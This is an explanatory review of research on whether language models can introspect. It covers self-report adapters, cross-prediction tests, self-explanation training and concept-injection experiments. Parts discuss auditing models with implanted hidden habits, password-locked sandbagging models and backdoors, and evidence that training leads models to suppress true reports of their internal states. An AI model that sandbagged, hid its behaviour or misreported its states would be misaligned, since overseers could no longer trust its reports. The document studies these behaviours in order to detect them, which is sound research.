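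This shows that the model can already turn the information into words, but not that it represents the habit as its own. If fine-tuning pushes the activations towards tidal pools, an adapter might only need to make the model name whatever concept is unusually active. The small adapters worked best near the middle of the network and worse in later layers, which would also make sense if they had to act before the network computed which words to output.

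Other results suggest that the adapter supplies part of the answer. When Shenoy and colleagues included the benign roles in the training set, the average rate of correct reports about a group of misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. The models had not changed, but the added roles had apparently biased the adapter against reporting harmful habits. Singh and colleagues exclude models trained for introspection from their tests because such training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability.

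With the delta-aware adapter, it is even less clear that the fine-tuned model is explaining itself. A standard adapter leaves the fine-tuning contribution Δh in the layer's output and adds to it. The delta-aware adapter replaces Δh with a processed version, so the network that writes the report no longer behaves like the fine-tuned model. It is closer to the original model with an added component that measures the change.

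A separate model can also describe the weight changes without running the fine-tuned model. *LoRAcles* describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them, with state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. The notes for one such model, *LoRAcle*, report that it predicted the correct description best when given the matching weights, worse with random numbers, and worst with the weights of another fine-tuned model. It was therefore evidently relying on what the weights contained.

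Running the fine-tuned model can still help. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover "skill documents", written instructions for a type of task, from adapters that contained the skill. A small writing adapter attached to the adapted model recovered 39 to 44 per cent of the key instructions, while methods that only read the weights recovered about 22 per cent at best. One of those methods scored 22.7 per cent with the right weights and 22.5 per cent with the wrong ones, so it had mostly learned what skill documents tend to contain. With the wrong skill attached, the writing adapter recovered less than 2 per cent.

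However, training had stored the document's text in these adapters. When adapters were trained only on answers that followed the document's instructions, the same approach recovered just 1 to 2 per cent of those instructions. Retrieving a stored text is evidently much easier than describing a habit in detail. The hidden topics and quirks in the other studies were also habits without a stored description, but a few words were enough to report them correctly.

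*Looking Inward* (2024), a study by Felix Binder and others, limits introspection to facts about a model that cannot be derived from its training data. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in this strict sense. Implanted habits usually don't qualify, because anyone who read the fine-tuning data could work them out. The distinction matters less to an auditor, who often can't see the data and mainly needs the report to be true.

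### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues say that their adapters often produce false reports, despite the preference training. When they attached an adapter to the original Llama model, many of the habits it reported came from its training set and were not real properties of the model. Every model in that training set had a habit to describe, so the adapter had no examples whose correct answer was that nothing had changed. Yoshida and colleagues' training data do include "largely unchanged" as an answer.

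Two sandbagging models from an earlier UK AI Security Institute study show how this affects an audit. With the adapter attached, 33.0 per cent of their responses claimed some kind of sandbagging, against 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Most of the claims had the wrong details, typically that the model would fail at some type of question unless the user gave a password, as in the training examples.

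Suppose one in 100 models sandbags and these rates hold in general. A single claim of sandbagging would then raise the probability that a model sandbags from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. Asking more questions would help if the false-report rate were the same for every model, but it probably varies. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless models of this size for comparison, and they warn that the two sandbaggers might resemble the training examples in some irrelevant way. *Weight Oracles* (2026) reports a similar problem with a weight reader for toy networks. The reader had learned statistical signs that often accompany a backdoor, and it did worse when the backdoor used a different pathway.

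The headline result on AuditBench does not measure this problem, because an agent that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit, even though an auditor would have to investigate all ten. False admissions can also mislead the agent. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a tool that steered the target towards honesty, the target often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent.

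Asking narrower questions may help. When Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions about specific habits, it answered more than 90 per cent of them correctly. Auditors can test a reported habit directly, for instance by asking the model to fix spelling and checking whether it adds errors. This is harder when the habit depends on a trigger that the adapter can't name. If the habit doesn't appear in the tests, the auditor can't tell whether the report was false or the tests never included the trigger.

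## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

An auditor who wants a description of a model can question that model or train a different one to describe it. If the second model does just as well, the first probably isn't using information that only it can access. Researchers test for this with *cross-prediction*. They train both models on the same facts about the first model, then compare how well each predicts new facts about the first model.

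### Predicting one's own answers

The test comes from *Looking Inward*, and it works as follows:

1. Record model A's answers to many ordinary questions.
2. Fine-tune A to predict properties of its own answers.
3. Fine-tune model B, in the same way and on the same number of examples, to predict A's answers.
4. Ask both models about A's answers to new kinds of question.

A typical question gives the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and asks for the second character of the reply the model would give. If A would reply "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers asked about a property of the reply because a model could otherwise ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and just reply as usual. They also forbade written reasoning.

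Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted them correctly 31.8 per cent of the time after training on Llama's answers. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model was better at predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent however much data it had, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the results either. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

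The self-trained models also learned roughly how likely they were to give different answers, although their training data contained only the most likely answer to each question. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If asked for the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70 per cent of the time. After training, Llama's predictions matched its real probabilities fairly well. Its average error fell from 23.0 points to 8.7, while GPT-4o's average error in predicting Llama was 21.3.

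Binder and colleagues then took a GPT-4o trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about the model itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. Naphade and colleagues report a similar effect without any training in self-prediction. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its replies, and it could then predict those words when asked. But a model that ignored the question about the first word and began its usual reply would also get it right, a weakness that Binder and colleagues avoided.

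A probably predicts itself by rerunning its own computation, which *Looking Inward* calls self-simulation, while B has to rely on patterns in the examples it saw. B is at a disadvantage only because it can't query A during the test. Anyone who can run A could ask it the original question and read off the second character, with no more computation and almost perfect accuracy. Song and colleagues cite the result as evidence of privileged self-access, but it doesn't seem to meet their own definition, which requires introspection to outperform any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation.

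### Where the advantage disappears

In *Looking Inward*, self-prediction worked only for short answers. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. Self-simulation would explain this, because a model might compute a word or two in one run through its layers but not a whole review.

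The doctor's question about her suggestion is closer to another of their tests, in which models predicted whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Llama's tendency to give way was evidently predictable, but Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting it. Training models to predict their own behaviour also did not consistently improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

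*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a negative result from a 2025 study of models' knowledge of language by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald. Researchers can test whether a model treats "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" as good English by asking it or by measuring the probability it gives the sentence. If models drew on their own knowledge when asked, each model's answers should match its own probabilities better than another model's, but the study found that they did not. A model can answer a question about grammar using what it learned from text about grammar, and other models were trained on much the same text.

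The temperature experiment by Song and colleagues also found no advantage, although it compared only sentences written at clearly low settings (0.5 or less) or clearly high ones (1.5 or more). This result provides little evidence about introspection on activations, because the sampler applies the temperature after the last layer has produced its scores. The temperature can affect later activations only through the words already chosen, which any reader can see. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature without writing a sentence first, it usually denied having one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature.

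### Labels taken from activations

A 2025 experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues relied on the idea that only the model itself could know an answer that comes from its own activations. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on short statements such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", measured how far the activations for each statement pointed in a chosen direction, and sorted the statements into two groups by the result. They then gave the model some statements with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did considerably better than chance, and they took this as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues later re-examined the experiment.

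However, a label computed from activations may still be predictable from the text. In one version, the direction came from a probe trained to detect whether a statement described wrongdoing, so a model could succeed by noticing that one group contained most of the wrongdoing. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the probe. The new direction was arbitrary, but it still gave every statement a number, so a model that could read its own activations should have learned the groups. Instead, accuracy fell almost to the level of always naming the larger group.

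In another version, the direction was a principal component, one of the directions along which activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the average of the word vectors entering the first layer, before the model has computed anything. Given the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model.

They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false evidence about known facts, for example that the capital of France is Rome. Yalon's team used the activations to calculate how strongly a model leaned towards Paris and towards Rome, and divided each result into three levels for the model to predict. A classifier given only the word vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the levels at least as well as the models did. For one of the two measures, it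 was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifier's training examples came from a pool of 450 and the model was given only 30. But much of the answer can be predicted from the names alone, perhaps because models have firmer beliefs about common names than rare ones.

Singh and colleagues argue that the models could have got these results without privileged access. They don't claim that the models ignored their activations or that no test of this kind could work. Cross-prediction is a better test because the outsider is another language model, which can use anything in the text that a simple classifier can.

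### Training models to explain their computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied the cross-prediction test to what happens inside a network. Li, Guo and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Barez and colleagues list this *privileged access hypothesis* among the core hypotheses of research on network internals.

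In these experiments, researchers fine-tune an explainer while the target model M stays fixed. When the explainer starts as a copy of M, they call this self-explanation. They acknowledge that the term is loose, because fine-tuning makes the copy differ from M. For each question q, an existing interpretability method T supplies the correct explanation, T(M, q). As in Diff Interpretation Tuning, training minimizes the average of −log P(T(M, q) | q), where P is the probability the explainer assigns to the correct explanation. The researchers train explainers on three kinds of question.

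The first kind is about what a feature represents. A feature here is a direction v in the residual stream, and its activation at a token is the dot product of v with the stream there. If v is most active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". A second language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be at each token of some text, and the description scores higher the more closely these predictions correlate with the real activations. For training, Li and colleagues used existing descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. The explainer is given a question such as "What does v mean at layer 12?", with v itself in place of a word.

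Another kind of question is about activation patching. Researchers give the target model the text "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. They replace its activations at one token, across a quarter of its layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes and to what. The explainer has to predict the result without running the experiment.

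The last kind, input ablation, is the one the doctor wants. The target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", then answers it again without the hint. The explainer sees the question and the hint, and has to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and if so, to what.

### Results

The table shows how well different explainers described features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first column gives another language model's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how closely descriptions of 1,550 new features matched the reference descriptions. The second column gives scores on a harder test, in which the explainers described whole activation vectors instead of dictionary features. These scores are correlations between predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100.

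| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned first | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The nearest-neighbour method copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set. The target did much better on both tests, so it had learned to do more than look up similar examples. It also beat Qwen by about 6 points on new features and by far more on whole activations.

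The judge's scores probably understate how good the descriptions were, because many of the reference descriptions were poor. Li and colleagues checked 100 descriptions that had scored zero and found the explainer at fault in only about a quarter. In one case, the reference description mentioned technical terms in computing, but the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", which matched the explainer's description.

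Self-explanation had a larger advantage when training data were scarce. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 per cent of the full training set, Llama scored about 54 points (71 per cent of its final score) and Qwen about 25 (35 per cent of its final score).

For the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen in both directions. These are the percentages of explanations that were exactly right:

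| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model explained itself better than the other could explain it. Without training, Qwen got 5.0 per cent right for patching and 8.9 per cent for ablation. In the ablation test, it predicted that removing the hint would change the answer only 8.6 per cent of the time.

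### Privileged access or shared representations

Singh and colleagues object that such an advantage follows from the architecture. A model already works with its own activation vectors, but another model must first learn how those vectors correspond to its own. They think the advantage is no more evidence of introspection, in the psychological sense, than a Spanish speaker's advantage in reading Spanish.

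The results for feature descriptions fit this objection well. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct described the target's features as well as the target did. Their activations are also very similar to the target's, while Qwen's are almost unrelated. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a matrix to translate the target's activations into its own. When Gemma 2 9B was the target, its chat-trained relative scored 57.1 and the target itself scored 43.5. Familiarity with the activations seems to matter, and a close relative is nearly as familiar with them as the target is.

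Li uses nearly the same facts to argue for privileged access. She points out in her essay that a model has direct access to its own computations, while an outside explainer needs training data to learn to align its representations with the target's. She therefore expects self-explanation to be more efficient for many kinds of question. The two sides largely agree about where the advantage comes from, but they define privileged access differently. Li requires only that the model explain itself better than an outsider with equal resources, and the comparison with Qwen supports her on that criterion. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own states as such, which these experiments don't test.

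Shared representations can't explain the input ablation results as easily. Those questions are ordinary text, so Llama has no vector from Qwen to translate, yet it still explained Qwen much worse than Qwen explained itself. In the patching experiment, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 64.0 to 59.9 per cent when Li and colleagues left the inserted activation out of the question, which was still higher than Llama's accuracy with the activation included. Most of Qwen's advantage must therefore have come from something other than reading that vector. Qwen may have computed its own answer to the text, as in *Looking Inward*.

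The size of this kind of advantage varies. If we ask only whether removing the hint would change the answer, and not what the new answer would be, Qwen scored 87.0 on itself and Llama scored 70.5 on Qwen. Llama scored 74.2 on itself, and Qwen scored 71.3 on Llama. Llama's small advantage is closer to the earlier finding that Llama 70B had no advantage in predicting whether it would give way to a user.

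### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Training a model to explain itself can change how it behaves, which makes the explanations it was trained on out of date. Li's essay lists this as an open problem and suggests that developers might have to keep generating new explanations. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this is often unnecessary, because a model trained on old explanations can end up describing its new behaviour.

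They mainly used Qwen3 8B and trained it on explanations of how removing a cue would change its answer. The loss has two parts:

L = −average log P(e | q) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The first part rewards the model for giving the recorded explanation e. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes it for changing its behaviour, using KL divergence to measure how far its answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. Behaviour still drifted somewhat, which can make a recorded explanation wrong. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the recorded explanation says that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model now answers B both times, that explanation is no longer true of it.

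When the two conflicted in this way, the trained model's explanations mostly fitted its current behaviour. The rate was 79 per cent for hints in exam questions, 82 per cent for moral judgements of Reddit stories (where the cue was whether the story was in the first or third person) and 63 per cent for refusals (where the cue was the user's stated role). Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. The models had not simply memorized their training explanations, because then they would have described the original model.

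One of their controls helps with the objection about shared representations. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the drifted model, using that model's current behaviour. Both models started from the same weights, so their representations should have been very similar. The copy was right about the drifted model 78.5 per cent of the time, whereas the drifted model was right about itself about 88 per cent of the time. The copy also developed the same habit, and explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour it had been trained to explain. An advantage in reading a similar model's activations can't account for this, but we would expect it if each model reruns its own computation to answer.

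Activation patching provides some support for this. Guo and colleagues copied activations between pairs of questions and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. In the coupled model, patches that changed one tended to change the other in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. In the original model, the correlation was 0.20. An explanation that depends on the answer will change when the answer does, as in the three-weight network whose report takes the finished choice as input. But these figures are for the answer given with the hint, and the explanation has to predict the answer given without it. For the answer without the hint, they found a positive correlation in only one of the two directions of patching, and they can't yet explain why.

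### When the coupling holds

According to Guo and colleagues, coupling depends on the training explanations staying mostly true of the model's current behaviour throughout training. Without the penalty for changing behaviour, the model soon matched the original on only about 54 per cent of questions, and its explanations then fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own. With the penalty, it matched the original on about 86 per cent.

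To test the condition directly, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share was correct for the current model and the rest were wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70 per cent were correct. At 60 per cent or less, the model's explanations came to describe both it and the original poorly. In all these runs, the model's behaviour matched the original's only about half the time, so staying close to its explanations matters more than staying close to its starting point.

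The training explanations can even come from a different model. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour while keeping Qwen's own behaviour close to the original's. The trained model's explanations still matched its own current behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of Llama or the original Qwen, though their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. This result fits poorly with a threshold of 70 per cent, because the explanations for the two models agreed on only 53 per cent of questions.

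The threshold probably depends on how the model is trained. Guo and colleagues measured it with a step size five times larger than usual, because at the usual size even a large share of wrong explanations did little harm. They also found that larger steps strengthened the coupling while making behaviour drift further, which their hypothesis would not predict. Low-rank adapters produced coupling only at ranks of 96 and above, even though adapters made behaviour drift less than full fine-tuning did. Guo and colleagues conclude that other factors must matter.

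The coupling also held for behaviour that the explanation training had not covered. Alongside that training, Guo and colleagues taught Qwen answers to invented science questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal". They gave it no explanations for these questions, but it correctly explained the effect of a hint on 90.5 per cent of them, and on 79.8 per cent of new invented questions. A model without this extra training explained the first model's behaviour no better than chance. In a more realistic test, they added warm, empathetic conversations to the training, which can make a model more deferential, and the model's explanations changed with its behaviour.

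A doctor could use a model trained this way to check whether her suggestion swayed its diagnosis, even after later fine-tuning had made the model more deferential. She would have to ask about each case, because the training doesn't teach the model to compare itself with its earlier version. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on one type of cue with a fixed form of question, so it is unclear how well the ability carries over to other kinds of explanation. The method also needs some examples in which the cue matters and some in which it doesn't. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever role the user claims, the correct explanation is nearly always that the role made no difference, and the model can learn to repeat this without examining anything.

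## Planting a concept inside a model and asking whether it notices

A model that answers questions about itself by rerunning a computation doesn't have to read the activations it already has. To test whether models can read their activations, researchers alter the activations directly without changing the text. An experimenter who pushes a model's activations towards the concept of bread knows something about the model's state that can't be inferred from the prompt. If the model reports a thought about bread before it has written anything that reveals the concept, the information must have come from inside the network.

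Lindsey used this method, *concept injection*, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply begins.
2. Do the same for 100 other words, and subtract their average from the recording for bread. The result is a steering vector v.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
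4. On injection trials, add the vector at the same layer while the model reads the question and answers. On control trials, add nothing.

The injection changes the stream from h to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The subtraction in step 2 removes whatever all the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information. A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, names the right concept, and doesn't mention the concept before claiming to notice something. A model that denies any injection and then starts talking about bread has failed.

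### Results with Claude

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "poetry". Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of injection trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, none of the nine models claimed to detect an injection. A correct report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that there was no injection. If half of all trials include an injection, a trial without a correct report still has a 44 per cent chance of including an injection.

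To check whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. Injecting a concept such as bread might also make a model more likely to bring it up, and claiming a detection would be one way to do so. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 to name any concept if it detected nothing, which let it mention the injected concept without claiming a detection. It still detected 18 per cent of injections.

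Opus 4.1 did much worse when nobody explained the experiment to it. When asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes in 42 per cent of trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Since the vector for bread comes from a prompt about bread, the injection might make the model behave as if it had read the word "bread." Lindsey therefore injected concepts while the model read unrelated sentences, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." In separate conversations, he asked the model to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thought about when reading it. At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often repeat the sentence correctly and also name the injected word, so the injection had not overwritten the text.

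Models can also change their own activations to some extent. Lindsey told them to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about aquariums. Both instructions made their activations match the aquarium vector more closely than usual, but the instruction to think about aquariums had the larger effect. In Opus 4.1 the effect faded by the last layer, so it hardly changed the words the model wrote. Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspection.

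### How one model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and scored whether the model detected an injection separately from whether it identified the concept. They were mainly interested in detection, since there is no obvious reason why pushing a model towards "bread" would make it report an injection. Morris and Plunkett regard detection as the strongest existing test against causal bypassing for the same reason.

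The researchers divided the outputs of the MLP layers into features, much as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did to trace the sum of 36 and 59. They found two groups that seem to produce the answer. *Gate* features, in the later layers, push the model towards "No" and are most active when no concept has been injected. *Evidence carriers* are most common just after the injection layer. They become more active as the stream moves further in a particular direction, and they suppress the gates. Some carriers respond to specific subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic.

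A much simplified version has one gate and two carriers:

e₁ = max(0, αv·d)

e₂ = max(0, −αv·d)

g = max(0, g₀ − e₁ − e₂)

Here d is a direction in the stream, e₁ and e₂ are the carriers, and g is the gate. The model answers "No" while g is high. If g₀ is 5, an injection that moves the stream by 4 along d, or by 4 the opposite way, lowers g to 1. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of carriers, which together cover many directions.

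To test this account, Macar and colleagues swapped feature values between runs. When they injected a concept but reset 200 gates to their values from a control run, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they injected no concept but set the gates to their values from an injection run, the model claimed to detect an injected thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Features that push towards "Yes" had almost no effect. Switching off all of one gate's carriers roughly doubled its activity, but no small group of carriers made much difference to detection.

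Identifying the concept relies on mechanisms largely separate from those for detecting it. The researchers made the model begin its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let it name the concept. Resetting the gates lowered its success rate only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Detection worked best when they injected concepts in the middle layers, while identification improved towards the late layers.

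### Training that creates the ability and training that hides it

Before later training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. To see when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, then trained some versions themselves. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the model claimed to detect injections more often when there were none.

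| Model | Difference |
|---|---|
| Official checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| The same, with more fine-tuning on preferred answers | −13.5 |
| The same, with direct preference optimization instead | +14.4 |
| The same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Official checkpoint after preference optimization | +9.8 |

To detect injections, the model apparently has to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, because seeing good answers alone isn't enough. The subject of the answers mattered much less, since training on any one part of the preference data gave the model some ability to detect injections. Macar and colleagues don't know how this training produces the gates.

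Training may also teach models to deny what they detect. Developers often train chat models to say that they have no thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training was suppressing true reports. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on one direction in a model's activations, and that removing it makes the model refuse harmful requests much less often. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, using a lower injection strength than before, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. False positives also rose, from 0 to 7.3 per cent, but if half of all trials included an injection, about nine in ten of the model's claims to have detected one would still be right.

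Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found another sign that models detect more than they report. They injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed the vector before asking about the injection. The injection could still affect the answer because a transformer stores some results of its computation at each token for later tokens to use in attention. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. They then added a document that explained how transformers can access their earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 per cent after an injection and 0.8 per cent without one.

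Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final matrix to the stream at an earlier layer to show which word the model would favour if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that training on human feedback might have taught the model to suppress such claims, but they didn't test this.

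The prompt's wording had large and sometimes puzzling effects. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B worse at telling injections from controls, lowering its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights. It could apparently detect a change but not identify what kind.

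### Teaching a model to detect injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models specifically for this task. They had a theoretical reason to expect it to work. If activations normally vary in a bell-shaped way, the best possible detector depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where the matrix Σ describes the normal variation. In one dimension, this is the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a number in the stream normally has a standard deviation of 2 and an injection shifts it by 8. The ratio is 4, and a threshold halfway between the two averages would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. The detector only needs a weighted sum of activations, which a network can easily learn to compute.

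They trained low-rank adapters for seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 other concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved from detecting 7.9 per cent of injections to detecting 95.5 per cent. It named the right concept 71.2 per cent of the time and had no false positives. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3 per cent.

The training taught the models to recognize a certain family of vectors. They also detected vectors calculated in other ways if these pointed in similar directions to the training vectors. When the cosine similarity was below 0.3, the models detected them at most 9 per cent of the time, even though they were just as long. This is partly because the training data included random vectors that the models were supposed to ignore.

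Being able to report an injection did not help models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 14.1 per cent of the time before the training and 39.6 per cent afterwards, partly because untrained models often produced gibberish under strong injections, while trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged other abilities, and Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent.

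So the training does not seem to have produced the kind of monitor Singh and colleagues have in mind, one whose signal the rest of the network would use.

### Detection or doubt

The online article *Introspection or entropy?* argues that injections make open-weight models less sure of their answers to any question, so a model that would normally give a firm "no" sometimes says "yes". It then names the right concept because the injected vector is still making that word more likely.

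Lindsey's questions about breathing underwater might not reveal this. Let d be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If we consider only those two answers, the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Suppose an injection raises d by 3. If d starts at −2, the probability of "yes" rises from 12 to 73 per cent. If d starts at −10, it rises from 0.005 to 0.09 per cent, and the experimenter will almost certainly see only "no". The article therefore compares changes in d itself. Across 14 open-weight models, injections moved d about as much for questions like "Is the Earth flat?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

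Models differed widely around that average. In the Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, d rose by 4.14 more for the question about injections, while in one with 32 billion it rose by 2.83 less. If injections cause general doubt, they should also make models less sure that the Earth is round. This happened in several models, but others became more confident. One model became more inclined to call an injection trial a control trial, which neither doubt nor detection should produce.

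*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) provides evidence against the general doubt explanation in two much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials. Injections lowered this ratio for ordinary questions with the answer "no", whereas general doubt should have raised it for those questions too.

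However, Lederman and Mahowald found that injections also made the models more suggestible. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. They then focused on layers where a model said yes clearly more often about itself than about another model. Even at those layers, with one setting, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had been injected itself, but suggestibility probably explains some of those correct answers.

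The circuit in Gemma is only a partial answer to the objection. If an injection worked by pushing the model in a single "yes" direction, reversing the injection should push it towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected both the difference and its opposite. The model detected both for 23.3 per cent of the pairs, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

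General doubt could explain it, though, because an injection in either direction might make a model less certain. Many of the gates respond to words in negative answers to questions of all kinds, so an injection may weaken any default "no" through this circuit. Injecting a concept while asking whether the Earth is flat would test this. If the same gates' activity fell just as far, they would not be specific to questions about the model's own state.

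### Guessing apples

Lederman and Mahowald also examined what models say when they detect an injection but name the wrong concept. In tests with 821 concepts, Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 per cent. The guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the researchers had injected.

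If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves.

Two further experiments support this conclusion. When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if they had injected it in the later layers. Wrong guesses also appeared earlier, typically about 12 words into a reply, while right ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The vector often seems to have needed time to pull the model away from its default guess.

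This fits the evidence from Gemma that detection and identification use different mechanisms. It also fits a result in *Introspection or entropy?*, where none of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when asked about a concept, such as oceans, if that concept was injected instead of an unrelated one.

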